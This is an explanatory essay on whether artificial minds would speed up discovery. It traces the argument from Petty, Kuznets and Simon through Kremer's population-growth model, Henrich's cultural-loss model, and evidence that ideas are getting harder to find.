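# Would artificial minds speed up collective progress? Population, communication and free time as drivers of discovery

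## The argument and the concepts it rests on

An explosion of discovery is a hypothetical period in which artificial minds add to human knowledge at many times the pace that people manage on their own. The usual case for expecting one begins with people rather than machines. For more than three centuries, writers on population have held that a society with more thinkers in closer contact finds out more, and it seems natural to add that thinkers need time free from other work. Software that can think would supply all of this in bulk: a computer can run many copies of it, the copies can exchange results in moments, and none of them sleeps. As a list of steps, the argument runs:

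1. Minds make discoveries, and once somebody has made a discovery everyone can use it.
2. The pace of discovery has risen with the number of thinkers, with the speed at which ideas travel between them, and with the time they have free for thought.
3. Artificial minds would raise all three, and each of them could also think faster than a person.
4. So discovery would explode.

The claim about the past is causal, and a quick look at history is not enough to settle it. Larger populations, more communication and more free time may have led to discoveries, but discoveries also increase all three. The claim about artificial minds is a forecast, and the verb in the last line is vague enough to cover several quite different futures.

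### Early statements

In *Essays on Mankind and Political Arithmetic*, William Petty (1682), an English physician and pioneer of economic statistics, imagined two Englands, each with 7.4 million people. In one, 4,690,000 of them live in London. In the other, London has only 96,000 people, and nearly everyone else lives in 1.2 million separate houses, each with about 24 acres. Petty asked which England would do better on a dozen counts. He preferred the scattered one for farming and feared what plague would do to the crowded one. He chose the great city for the arts, because an "ingenious curious man" is more likely to be found among four million people than among four hundred. He also chose it for useful learning, because in a vast city people can find help with even the oddest project. The two Englands have the same population and differ in how many people an inventor can reach, though later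 writers quote the line about the ingenious man as a point about population size.

In *Population Change and Aggregate Output*, the economist Simon Kuznets (1960) argued that a larger population produces more discoverers. He supposed that 0.05 percent of any population are geniuses and that larger fractions are talented or distinctly able, though he meant the figures only as illustrations. If a growing country educates its new members as well as the old, it ends up with more geniuses in absolute terms, and so with more people adding to the stock of "tested, useful knowledge". Kuznets thought each of them would also discover more than before. He argued that fields feed one another, so a larger body of researchers leaves fewer gaps between chemistry, physics and physiology, and that creative work thrives on close contact, which is why it clusters in cities. He dismissed the worry about diminishing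 returns because the universe is so vast compared with what people know about it. He also called the argument "clearly venturesome", with good reason, since by his own account the records gave no sign that differences in population growth did much to explain why incomes grew faster in some countries than in others.

Julian Simon (1994), in *Population's Effects on Technology and Productivity*, a draft chapter of his book *The Ultimate Resource*, argued more forcefully that improvements come from minds, so their amount depends on how many people are available to use theirs. He included taxi dispatchers and supermarket clerks as well as scientists. To the objection that China and India should then have led the world, he replied that both were comparatively poor when he wrote and so could educate a smaller share of their people, although India's large population still gave it one of the world's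 largest scientific communities. For earlier centuries, he borrowed David Hume's explanation that Europe's small rival states left people freer to think and trade than one vast empire did. This was a large concession, because if institutions determine whether people make discoveries, population is one factor among several, and the argument works only while the others stay constant. By then another economist, Michael Kremer, had put the population claim into a formal model.

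The machine half of the argument developed separately, and its first well-known statement does not depend on population size. I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. He reasoned that since designing machines is one such activity, the machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, predicted that the means to create superhuman intelligence would arrive within thirty years. He expected progress after that to be "much more rapid", and to include the creation of still more intelligent entities on a still shorter timescale. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, recast the intelligence explosion as a question about growth rates, asking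 how much extra thinking ability a mind gains when it uses its thinking to make better minds.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that an intellect could outdo present humanity by running faster, by combining very many ordinary minds, or by thinking in ways no human can. He called the second kind collective superintelligence and pointed out that humanity has already moved toward it. World population has grown at least a thousandfold since the Pleistocene, and spoken language, and perhaps cities, writing and printing, also greatly increased humanity's collective intelligence. To show where further population growth would lead, he imagined MegaEarth, a planet with today's communications and a million times today's population. If one person in 10 billion is a Newton or an Einstein, MegaEarth would have 700,000 of them alive at once.

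This is Kuznets's calculation with a bigger multiplier, and it counts geniuses without showing what their discoveries would add up to. *Superintelligence 5* (2014), a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, discussed how much more intelligent human systems become as they gain members. Its writer found little on this beyond studies of how team size, city size and collaboration affect productivity.

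The argument is now known by a phrase from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who expects powerful AI to amount to a "country of geniuses in a data center". *AI can dramatically expand human agency* (Crawford, 2025) reports his prediction that such an AI could speed up fields like biology and medicine tenfold and so fit a century of progress into a decade, although Amodei also listed limits that more intelligence does not remove. Crawford, who writes on the history of technology, describes the workforce this would require as copies of one trained model, as many as the data centers can hold, working around the clock.

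### Ideas, effort and elasticity

Everyone can use a discovery because ideas have a property economists call nonrivalry. A recipe is nonrival because one person's use of it leaves as much for everyone else, whereas a loaf of bread is gone once someone eats it. Kuznets came close to this notion when he wrote that knowledge is applied across national borders, so an accounting of the returns to research has to include the extra output abroad. Because ideas are nonrival, a bigger population need not spread them more thinly. The work of discovery is done once, and the benefit then multiplies with the number of users. Using an idea still takes preparation. Simon remarked that libraries in India hold the same technical knowledge as libraries in the United States, but that nobody can adapt it to local needs without schooling.

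Everything known that helps anyone to produce or discover makes up the stock of ideas, which growth economists write as A. "Progress" in their formulas means the growth of A. The input to it is research effort, L:

research effort (L) = number of thinkers × hours each gives to discovery × work done per hour

As an illustration, suppose a million human researchers each work 2,000 hours a year, while a company runs 100,000 artificial researchers for all 8,760 hours, each doing ten times as much per hour as a person. There are a tenth as many artificial researchers, but they work 4.38 times as long and ten times as fast, so they supply about 4.4 times the effort of the humans. Because number, hours and speed multiply, fairly ordinary gains in each can produce a large gain overall. Communication, which this calculation leaves out, changes what the effort yields by letting each thinker start from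 what the others know and skip what they have already tried.

The product also treats ten thinkers as equal to one thinker at ten times the speed, which is plainly wrong for some tasks. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. A person running at ten times normal speed would find it ten times sooner, while ten people searching in parallel would find it only a little sooner. L is best read as a measure of the work put in, not of how much that work produces.

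What comes out depends on an elasticity, the percentage change in an output that a one percent change in an input causes. In symbols, for an input x and an output y:

elasticity = (dy / y) ÷ (dx / x)

If the elasticity is constant, multiplying the input by k multiplies the output by k raised to the power of the elasticity. At an elasticity of 1, ten times the effort yields ten times as many discoveries a year. At 0.5 it yields 3.2 times as many, and at 0.1 only a quarter more. MegaEarth, with a million times the thinkers, would make discoveries a thousand times as fast as Earth at an elasticity of 0.5, and about four times as fast at 0.1. Kuznets's belief that each researcher finds more when there are more researchers amounts to an elasticity above 1. If the elasticity is low, a person can accept every premise about numbers, contact and free time and still expect rather little speedup. The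 elasticity is one of the quantities in the idea production function, which economists use to relate new ideas to research effort and the existing stock of ideas.

### How to measure progress

Nobody can count ideas directly, so researchers use proxies. Kuznets conceded that no simple measure of the stock or flow of new knowledge was available.

Economists mostly use total factor productivity, which is the part of output growth that remains after they subtract the contributions of extra capital and labor. Suppose that output grows by 3 percent in a year, capital by 3 percent and labor by 1 percent, and that a third of all income goes to the owners of capital. Capital then accounts for 1 point of the growth, labor for about 0.7, and productivity for the remaining 1.3. Robert Solow and Edward Denison did such calculations, and Simon took the large remainder they found as a sign of how much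 technical knowledge matters. But the remainder also includes any errors in the other figures. It reflects an idea only once somebody uses it in production, which may be decades after the discovery, and it misses much of the idea's value to the people who benefit. One of Simon's examples is anesthesia, which even the richest ruler once could not buy. Output statistics record what hospitals spend on it but very little of the benefit to patients of being spared pain.

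Patents have dates and are easy to count. According to Simon, people in Britain from the 1500s to the 1800s filed more agricultural patents and published more books on farming when the population was larger. They did so too when food was expensive, which he also attributed to population growth. The increase may have come from having more inventors, or merely from more demand for inventions. Patent counts also leave out most small improvements, such as a supermarket clerk's quicker way of wrapping meat, and an invention may be patented years after it was made. Simon describes a hand-cranked drywall lift that stood in a corner for years until its inventor's son began tinkering with it and took out a patent.

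Counts of scientific papers measure how much researchers publish, which can grow even if they discover no more than before. Lists of major advances, or of famous problems solved, are meant to count only what matters. One commenter on *Superintelligence 5* claimed to have found, using four such lists, that significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. He guessed that the number of scientists rose by about the same factor, so the total rate of advances hardly changed. He posted no data in the discussion, so the figure deserves little weight. One reply, which applies to any such list, is that people judge an advance against others of its time, so they pick out the top work in every period and leave out the growing amount of lesser work. A list that gives each century roughly equal space would show a constant flow of advances whatever the true rate.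 Kuznets, who judged by the general course of science and technology, saw acceleration over much of the same period.

Counting solved problems also measures progress incompletely, because it covers only questions that somebody has already thought to ask and whose answers somebody can check.

### Three meanings of "explosion"

Writers on the subject often fail to distinguish three conclusions, and an example with small numbers can show how they differ. If a field has 100 known results and adds two a year, its stock of ideas grows by 2 percent.

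A **one-time speed-up** follows if research effort rises tenfold and then stays there. Suppose a field has 100 results and now adds 20 a year, with later results no harder to find than earlier ones. The stock's growth rate jumps to 20 percent, then falls because the same 20 results are added to an ever larger stock. After ten years the stock is 300 and growth is under 7 percent; after thirty years the stock is 700 and growth is under 3 percent. If results also get harder to find, growth fades sooner. The field keeps everything it gained, and people who lived through the first decade might well call it an explosion.

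**Steadily faster growth** means that the growth rate rises, say from 2 percent to 5, and stays there. The field then has to add more results each year than the year before. If effort does not grow by itself, something outside the field has to keep increasing it, such as investors who build more data centers every year. Once they stop adding data centers, the growth rate starts to fall.

**Self-sustaining acceleration** is acceleration in the strict sense. The growth rate keeps rising without outside additions, because discoveries increase the effort that goes into making further discoveries. If the stock takes ten years to double, then five, then two and a half, and each doubling continues to take half as long as the one before, the stock doubles an unlimited number of times within twenty years. No physical process can keep that up. Crawford sketches an economy in which machines remove the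 need for labor, and growth accelerates until technology reaches the best that the laws of physics allow, then continues at a constant rate. He also notes that the very long run already looks like acceleration: world output grew by less than a hundredth of a percent a year in the stone age, by a fraction of a percent in the agricultural age, and by single-digit percentages in the industrial age. Those figures alone are not enough to distinguish an economy that speeds itself up from one that received a few large pushes.

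The numbered premises are enough to support a one-time speed-up, as long as the elasticity is not close to zero and nothing other than thinking holds the work back. Self-sustaining acceleration requires the further premise that discoveries increase research effort quickly enough to outpace any rise in the difficulty of finding the next ones. Good's argument has a premise of this kind, since his machine designs better machines, but he assumed that each improvement would be large enough to keep the process going. A data center full of brilliant biologists could cure many diseases without making the data center bigger or the biologists cleverer. Crawford attributes to Amodei a forecast of a century of biology in ten years, which is a tenfold pace and could come true even if the pace dropped back in the eleventh year.

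## Whether more people produce more ideas

World population is the only count of thinkers that reaches back into prehistory. In 1960, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted a curve to 2,000 years of population estimates. A rule in which the growth rate rises with the number of people matched the estimates very well, while exponential growth, which has a constant percentage rate, matched them poorly. Extended forward, the curve gave an infinite population on Friday, November 13, 2026, a date the three presumably chose as a joke.

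A growth rate that rises with population implies that people affect one another's growth, which requires contact between them. Exponential growth does not require contact, because two populations that each grow by 1 percent a year also grow by 1 percent combined. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, points out that people can hold each other back by competing for resources or help each other by copying innovations. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, supplied an economic account of how the copying would work, which von Foerster's group had not offered.

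### Kremer's model

The model combines two older ideas. The first, from Kuznets and Simon, is that more people means more inventors. Kremer assumes that each person's chance of inventing something doesn't depend on the size of the population, so twice as many people produce twice as many inventions. The second, from Thomas Malthus, is that technology limits population. When income rises above subsistence, more children survive, and the population grows until income falls back to subsistence.

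Let A be the level of technology, p the population and α a number between 0 and 1. The amount of land is fixed. Total output is

Y = A p^α

Because α is below 1, each additional worker on the same land adds less than the one before. Income per person is therefore y = A p^(α−1), which falls as population rises. Population settles at the size where income equals the subsistence level, ȳ:

p = (A / ȳ)^(1/(1−α))

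With α at two-thirds, which Kremer thought reasonable for a farming economy, the exponent is 3, and technology that is 1 percent better supports about 3 percent more people. In growth rates:

growth rate of p = growth rate of A ÷ (1 − α)

The research half of the model says that technology grows at a rate proportional to the number of possible inventors, where g stands for research productivity per person:

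growth rate of A = g p

Substituting this into the line above gives

growth rate of p = [g ÷ (1 − α)] × p

So the growth rate of population is proportional to population itself, and each doubling takes half as long as the last. Such a formula reaches infinity in finite time, which no real population can do. Coefficient Giving's *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman's account of his work for general readers, notes that people take time to adopt innovations and that these delays are enough to prevent an infinity. Up to that point, the model describes self-sustaining acceleration in the strict sense, with people producing the ideas that feed more people.

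The research equation is a special case of the idea production function, which in its general form is

dA/dt = θ L^λ A^φ

The constant θ sets the scale, λ measures how strongly output responds to research effort L, and φ measures how much the existing stock of ideas helps or hinders. Kremer's simple version uses population for L and sets both exponents to 1. Setting φ to 1 is a strong assumption, because it means a given number of inventors improves technology by the same percentage however advanced it already is. But growth still speeds up, only less sharply, if each invention adds a fixed amount (φ = 0), because the growth rate of population is then proportional to p^(2/3).

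### The population record

To test the model, Kremer assembled estimates of world population from one million BC to 1990 and divided them into 37 periods. He compared the population at the start of each period with the average growth rate over that period. According to his figures, 4 million people lived in 10,000 BC, and the population was growing by less than 0.005 percent a year. In the year 1 there were 170 million, growing by 0.06 percent. By 1800 there were 900 million, growing by 0.6 percent, and by 1960 about 3 billion, growing by 2 percent.

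In his main regression, each additional billion people is associated with 0.52 percentage points more annual growth, with a standard error of 0.03, and population accounts for 92 percent of the variation in growth rates. If technology advanced independently of population, the slope should be zero. The fitted line also passes almost exactly through the origin, as it should if growth is proportional to population. The slope hardly changes when he drops the data from before 200 BC. When he gives long periods more weight, the slope is 0.50, but population explains only 62 percent of the variation.

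Postwar growth is evidence against the idea that technology sped up by itself, with each invention making the next one easier and population merely following. Kremer showed that this would require φ to be about 4, so every doubling of the technology level would multiply its growth rate by eight. Technology roughly doubled in the decades after the Second World War, but its growth rate did not rise eightfold.

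This is a good argument against one rival, but the regression is limited because its data contain no measure of ideas. Population size is the supposed cause of invention, and population growth is the only sign that invention took place. Anything else that made large populations grow faster, such as farmers spreading onto new land, would produce the same slope.

### How much of the record is guesswork

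Kremer took most of his numbers from the *Atlas of World Population History* by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones (1978). They based the figures after 200 BC largely on historical sources such as Roman and Chinese censuses, and the earlier ones on archaeology and anthropology. Roodman quotes them as saying, "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often."

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) concluded that the population figures for 10,000 to 400 BC derive from a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. The best-grounded of the newer archaeological estimates he examined were, if anything, slightly at odds with steady acceleration. He agreed that growth sped up in the centuries around the industrial revolution, but found almost no evidence that this continued an older trend. He argued that a single jump in the growth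 rate fits the evidence at least as well.

Kremer anticipated part of this. He argued that random errors in the estimates tend to hide a relationship between population and growth, because an underestimated population looks small and then seems to grow fast. He also repeated the regression with three other sets of estimates and again found positive slopes, from 0.50 to 0.82. This second check is weaker than it looks because, as Roodman notes, historians of population have long copied and adjusted one another's figures.

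Where the population series differ, the choice between two plausible guesses decides whether growth accelerated at all before the modern period. For the year 1, the estimates Kremer printed range from 133 million to 300 million. If population rose from 4 million in 10,000 BC to 170 million in the year 1, it grew by about 0.04 percent a year over that period and by 0.06 percent over the following fifteen centuries. In the series that starts with 300 million, it grew by less than 0.04 percent a year from the year 1 to 1500, which is slightly slower than the growth needed to reach 300 million from the same 4 million.

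A commenter on Garfinkel's post accepted that the ancient figures are probably too noisy to use, but denied that this favors a single step. The commenter argued that the remaining evidence, slow growth in the distant past and clear acceleration after 1500, fits smooth acceleration with random shocks better than a few separate eras of constant growth. The model with separate eras also needs more adjustable numbers. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* similarly calls the past data a reasonable but ambiguous fit with acceleration. The record since 1500 agrees with Kremer's model, but it covers only one industrial revolution, during which many things besides population changed.

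### Regions that the sea cut off

Kremer's second test compares separate regions rather than using world totals. When the ice age ended, around 10,000 BC, rising seas flooded the land bridges and almost ended contact between the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and the small Flinders Island nearby. If the regions began with similar technology and population density, the larger ones had more inventors and should have had more advanced technology by 1500, just after Columbus's voyage.

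| Region | Population around 1500 | Land area (thousand km²) | People per km² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 407 million | 83,980 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 14 million | 38,430 | 0.36 |
| Australia | 200,000 | 7,690 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 1,200 to 5,000 | 68 | 0.018 to 0.074 |
| Flinders Island | none | 0.68 | none |

The figures are Kremer's, except that his table gives ten times this area for Flinders Island, evidently by mistake, since his text gives 680 square kilometers. He ranked the regions' technology in the same order as their land area, with the Old World first. The Americas came next, with farming, cities and elaborate calendars, followed by Australia, whose people hunted and gathered. He wrote that Tasmania lacked even the boomerang, the spear-thrower and stone tools with handles. The last inhabitants of Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated them. If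 technology were unrelated to initial population, four regions would fall into this order by chance one time in 24, and all five one time in 120.

Those odds are evidence against pure chance, but not against other causes that come with land area. A larger landmass has more climates and more wild plants and animals that people might domesticate, and the Old World had more of all these as well as more people. There are also only five cases, and the order is easier to predict once one knows the outcome.

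Kremer also tried to predict the densities themselves. He chose the value of g/(1 − α) that gives the Old World its actual 4.85 people per square kilometer. With that value, the model gave about 0.03 for both Australia and Tasmania, close to the estimates in the table, but only 0.056 for the Americas, less than a sixth of the estimate. The value he chose was also about six times the slope of his main regression. He said that differences in land quality and an underestimate of the population in 10,000 BC might explain the mismatches, and allowed that the simple research equation might be wrong.

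### Tasmania, Oceania and the laboratory

The Tasmanians did more than fall behind. Archaeologists have found that they once made bone tools and later stopped. Kremer's simple model cannot produce this, because even a tiny population invents something and never forgets it. In *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich proposed a model in which each generation has to relearn every skill. Learners try to copy the most skillful person they know. Most do worse, a few do better by luck or insight, and the best of them becomes the next generation's teacher. The average change in skill per generation is

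change in skill = −c + s (0.577 + ln N)

where N is the number of learners, c is how far a typical copy falls short of the original, and s is how widely the copies vary. Below a certain N the losses win. If c is eight times s, a population needs about 1,700 learners to keep the skill. If a harder skill makes c nine times s, it needs about 4,500. Kremer put Tasmania's population at between 1,200 and 5,000, so on this account its people could have kept simple tools and lost complicated ones once the sea separated them from the mainland.

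Henrich's model supports the premise for small groups but weakens it for large ones. In Kremer's model, ten times as many people produce ten times as many inventions. In Henrich's, the pace of improvement rises with the logarithm of population size, so each tenfold increase adds the same amount, whether the population grows from a thousand to ten thousand or from a hundred million to a billion.

Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd (2010), in *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania*, compared population and tools in ten island societies around the time of early European contact. They counted kinds of fishing and shellfishing tools because the islanders exploited fairly similar seas. Larger populations tended to have more kinds of tool, although the Trobriand Islands, with 8,000 people, had only 19 and Yap, with under 5,000, had 43. At the extremes, Malekula had 1,100 people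 and 13 kinds of tool, while Hawaii had 275,000 people and 71 kinds. Hawaii therefore had 250 times Malekula's population and about five and a half times as many kinds of tool, an elasticity of roughly 0.3. This elasticity describes the stock of tools people had kept, and the elasticity for the rate of invention may differ.

An experiment can vary group size while keeping everything else the same. In *Experimental evidence for the influence of group size on cultural complexity*, Maxime Derex and colleagues (2013) had groups of 2, 4, 8 and 16 people play a computer game in which they built a simple arrowhead or a more complicated fishing net. All the players first saw how to make both and could then learn from others in their group. Larger groups lost less of what they had been shown, and they more often improved the designs and retained both skills.

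Krist Vaesen and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, rejected the wider use of such results. They argued that Henrich's model gives population its large effect only under implausible conditions, such as learners seeking out and copying the best performer, whereas children in small traditional societies learn a great deal from their parents. They also found that the archaeological and ethnographic evidence conflicts with the models' predictions. Among hunter-gatherers, for example, most studies had not found that larger populations have richer toolkits, and the environment explained the differences better.

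A second experiment gave the opposite result to Derex's. In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (2019), Nicolas Fay and colleagues had 543 people make paper planes in chains of generations. Each participant could study planes by one, two or four people from the generation before. Those who saw more planes had access to better ones, yet flight distances improved over the generations only in the chains where people saw a single plane. The researchers suspected that seeing several designs at once overloaded people's memory and made it harder to pick out the best.

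The two experiments don't really conflict over whether more people help. Derex's players started with a complicated skill that they could lose, so a larger group was more likely to include someone who had kept it. Fay's participants already knew roughly how to fold a plane, and more examples helped only if they could choose among them. Additional people add variation, which helps little until someone picks out the good variants.

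### China, India and Belgium

Simon had answered the objection about China and India by pointing to their poverty. The first of Kremer's two replies was that ideas cross borders. Belgium is richer than Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, though it has fewer people, because its schools and institutions let it use what people elsewhere have invented. We can therefore learn little about where technology came from by comparing countries in contact, so Kremer looked for regions without contact.

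His second reply concerns income. Very poor people may have little chance to invent, and a larger population on the same land makes everyone poorer. Suppose each person's chance of inventing is proportional to income raised to the power δ. With technology held constant, total invention is then proportional to p^(1−(1−α)δ), where p is population. At α = 2/3, additional people reduce the total only if δ is above 3, meaning that the chance of inventing rises faster than the cube of income. Kremer thought this unlikely. He added that, over the long run, population rose because technology had already improved, so income per person stayed roughly level and the problem did not arise.

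The answer preserves the explanation of the historical pattern but weakens the premise. Adding only people gives an elasticity of two-thirds if δ is 1 and one-third if δ is 2. In the long historical record, the food and tools needed to support people grew along with the population, so an increase in numbers alone would have achieved less.

### The end of the loop

In Kremer's data, population growth stopped accelerating around 1960. The annual rate was 2.0 percent in the 1960s and 1.8 percent in the 1980s, even though population had risen from 3 billion to almost 4.5 billion. Roodman puts the peak at 2.1 percent in 1968 and notes that the rate has since fallen by half. For the 2019 population of about 7.7 billion, Kremer's slope would imply growth of 4 percent a year, but the actual rate was around 1 percent. Slate Star Codex's blog essay about von Foerster's curve, *1960: The Year the Singularity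 Was Cancelled* (2019), takes its title from this change in the trend.

Kremer's fuller model predicts a break of this kind. People can have children only so fast, so once technology improves faster than population can keep up with, income per person begins to rise. At high incomes, people choose smaller families. His reasons include longer education and higher wages, which mean parents give up more pay for time spent raising children. Worldwide, Roodman reports, births per woman fell from almost 5 in the early 1950s to about 2.5 in the late 2010s.

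New ideas once made the world richer and so increased its population, but since birth rates fell, a richer world no longer produces thinkers in proportion to its wealth. The fall doesn't suggest that each person became less likely to invent something, and total invention can keep rising while population does. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, argues that this feedback and its later weakening explain both the acceleration of world output over 10,000 years and the steady growth of income per person in the leading economies over the last 150. He and others are interested in artificial workers because their numbers could again rise with output.

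Roodman refitted the historical curve in 2020, mainly to world output, the total value of goods and services. Kremer's method had added a random error to each period as a whole, while Roodman's allows for shocks at every moment, so that a plague early in a century reduces growth in the rest of it. He estimated that the growth rate of output rises with output raised to the power 0.55. Any power above zero means that growth accelerates, and his curve, projected forward, reaches infinity at a median date of 2047. But output in 1820 was higher than in 95 percent of the paths his model generated from earlier data, and growth since 1990 has been slower than the model predicts. The older part of the series also does not provide an independent check on Kremer's result, because it is largely the same population estimates multiplied by an income near subsistence.

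### How strong the effect is

Roodman's estimate of the exponent on population was about half Kremer's 1.03, which greatly changes the elasticity of discovery. To separate λ from φ, Kremer combined two conditions. In the long farming era, growth was roughly proportional to population, so λ − (1 − α)(1 − φ) equals about 1. In modern leading economies, technology has grown by around 2 percent a year and population by 1 percent, which in his model means that λ/(1 − φ) equals 2. Together, these conditions give φ = 0.4 and λ = 1.2. With Roodman's exponent of about 0.5 in place of 1 in the first condition, they give φ = 0.7 and λ = 0.6.

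At a given state of knowledge, ten times as many people would then make discoveries 16 or 4 times as fast, depending on which curve one fits to much the same uncertain numbers. Both results support the view that a larger population makes discoveries faster, and even the lower one is a substantial gain. Neither isolates the effect of the additional people, because historical populations also gained cities, markets and schools as they grew, and λ includes whatever those contributed.

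## Why new ideas take more and more researchers

In Kremer's simplest model, twenty times as many inventors improve technology twenty times as fast. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) report in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that American research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s. Yet productivity grows no faster now than it did then, and by most measures more slowly.

Charles Jones, who co-wrote the paper, had noticed the mismatch 25 years earlier. The leading growth model of the time, by Paul Romer, implied that a larger research workforce would permanently raise the growth rate. In *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995), Jones pointed out that the number of American research scientists and engineers had risen about fivefold since 1950, while growth showed no upward trend. He kept Romer's account of nonrival ideas but changed the exponents in the equation for how research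 produces new ones.

### The idea production function

Jones's equation is the general form of Kremer's:

dA/dt = θ L^λ A^φ

The left side is the flow of new ideas, or how much the stock A grows in a year. A better way of organizing laboratories would raise the constant θ, so the same research effort L would yield more new ideas.

The duplication exponent λ measures how much the flow of new ideas grows when more people work at the same time. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the flow. If λ is 0.5, doubling the effort raises the flow by only 41 percent, because researchers repeat each other's work or race for the same result.

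The exponent φ describes how past discoveries affect new ones. If φ is positive, what people already know helps them find more, as calculus helped physicists. If φ is negative, each discovery makes the next one harder to make. Economists compare this to fishing out a pond.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate of A = θ L^λ ÷ A^β, where β = 1 − φ

β is the difficulty exponent, which Kremer's simple model sets to zero. If β is above zero, growth slows whenever effort stays constant. Each doubling of A divides the growth rate by 2^β, which is 2 if β is 1 and 8 if β is 3. This can happen even when old ideas help. With φ at 0.5, a larger stock does produce more new ideas each year, but not enough to maintain the percentage rate.

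For growth to stay steady, L^λ has to rise as fast as A^β. In growth rates, λ times the growth of L must equal β times the growth of A, so

steady growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of L

The ratio λ/β is the return to research, r. It is the number of times the stock eventually doubles when effort doubles once. If r is one-third, effort has to grow by 3 percent a year to keep A growing by 1 percent.

Research effort can grow faster than the population while a rising share of workers goes into it, but that share cannot exceed 100 percent. In the long run, human research effort can therefore grow only about as fast as the population. In *AI and Economic Growth*, a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Jones (2025) described this as the less intuitive consequence of the obvious points that living standards depend on ideas and that ideas come from people.

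Knowledge also has an indirect effect, since a more productive economy can spend more on laboratories. In *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles*, Le Van, Nguyen-Trong and colleagues (2026) include both effects in one model and still find that long-run growth depends on population growth. Better research methods or a larger research budget raise the level of output but not its long-run growth rate. If old knowledge also goes out of use and new ideas become hard enough to find, the model can alternate between bursts of innovation and slumps. The researchers chose the numbers behind those swings to test the theory, not to match any real economy.

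### What Bloom and colleagues measured

By definition, the growth rate equals research effort multiplied by research productivity, so dividing growth by effort shows how much each unit of effort contributes. A headcount would be a misleading measure of effort because researchers differ in skill and equipment. Bloom and colleagues instead divided research spending by the average wage of men with at least a college degree, which gives the number of typical graduates the spending could have paid for.

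Computer chips are a well-known example. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, or grown roughly 35 percent a year. Keeping up that rate now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did then, so research productivity has fallen by about 7 percent a year.

The paper includes cases like this because the national figures have another possible explanation. As an economy grows, its researchers may spread over more and more products. Total effort would then rise even if the effort behind each product stayed the same and ideas were no harder to find. Following one product at a time tests this explanation. For corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat, yields rose at a fairly steady pace for half a century while spending on seed and crop research grew much faster, so research productivity fell by about 5 percent a year. For cancer and heart disease,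 the paper compared the years of life saved with the number of publications and clinical trials, and found a similar rate of decline. Among individual companies, judged by growth in sales and similar measures, research productivity fell by an average of about 10 percent a year.

These figures also give β if λ is 1, because research productivity then equals θ ÷ A^β and falls β times as fast as A grows. In the American economy as a whole, research productivity fell by about 5 percent a year while total factor productivity rose by a little over 1.6 percent, so β is about 3.1. For chips, research productivity fell by 7 percent a year while density rose by 35 percent, so β is 0.2. Each doubling of chip density therefore made further progress only slightly harder, even though chips are the standard example of ideas getting harder to find. Chip research needed so many more people because the doublings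 came so fast.

For the whole economy, r is then about one-third, whereas Kremer's modern figures gave 2. Both estimates use roughly the same growth in technology, but Kremer divided it by population growth of about 1 percent a year, while Bloom's group divided it by growth in research effort of around 4 percent. Which estimate to use depends on whether everyone counts as a thinker or only researchers do.

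### Disputes over ideas and effort

Growth can stay steady as ideas get harder to find, as long as research effort keeps rising. The Progress Forum essay *Draft for comment* makes this point, and calls the common reading of these results, that progress must soon stop, a misunderstanding. The formula is consistent with this, but it also shows how much steady growth depends on effort continuing to rise.

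Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* raised another objection, that ideas are getting harder to find only under the percentage measure the paper adopts. Its predecessor, *Must-Read*, a comment on an earlier version of the paper, counted 25 doublings of chip density since the early 1970s, which makes chips about 32 million times as dense. The next doubling therefore adds about 32 million times as much density as the first did. If it takes 18 times as many researchers, each adds well over a million times as much as a researcher in the 1970s did.

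This is correct, and it shows that β depends on the units. Suppose the usefulness of a chip rises with the fifteenth root of its density, so that a thousandfold increase in density makes the chip 1.6 times as useful. Usefulness then grows a fifteenth as fast as density, and β rises from 0.2 to 3, the same as in the wider economy, even though the research and the chips are the same. Economists have a reason to prefer percentages, since a given percentage gain in productivity means about the same percentage gain in income whether a country is rich or poor. But a β for transistors doesn't measure the same thing as a β for national productivity, so the two aren't directly comparable.

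Total factor productivity also misses much of the value of free or rapidly improving software, so some of the apparent decline may be a measurement error. This is less of a problem for the crop and chip studies, because harvests and transistors are easy to measure.

Problems with measuring effort point in the same direction. For the national figures, Bloom's group used spending on "intellectual property products", which includes software, films and music as well as research. Many improvements also come from people whom no research budget covers, such as Simon's supermarket clerks, and Jones himself counts entrepreneurs and business people among the sources of ideas. If the number of such people grew only about as fast as the workforce, total effort rose more slowly than research spending, and r lies between one-third and 2. Even with perfect data, dividing one growth rate by another would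 be a rough method, and such trends give only the ratio of λ to β. If λ is 0.5 rather than 1, β is about half as large and r stays much the same.

### Why each researcher finds less

People tend to make the easier discoveries first. An amateur with a prism could once do important work in optics, but finding a new particle now takes an accelerator many kilometers long. More capable artificial minds would find any given result sooner, which raises θ in the equation but leaves β unchanged, so they would get through the easy problems faster and then face the hard ones.

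Duplication, by contrast, depends on how many people are working now, not on how much they already know. If two laboratories race to sequence the same gene, the second to finish adds little, and a larger field has more such races. Artificial researchers could avoid some of this if one system assigned them different problems. But copies of the same model may tend to have the same ideas, which would make duplication worse.

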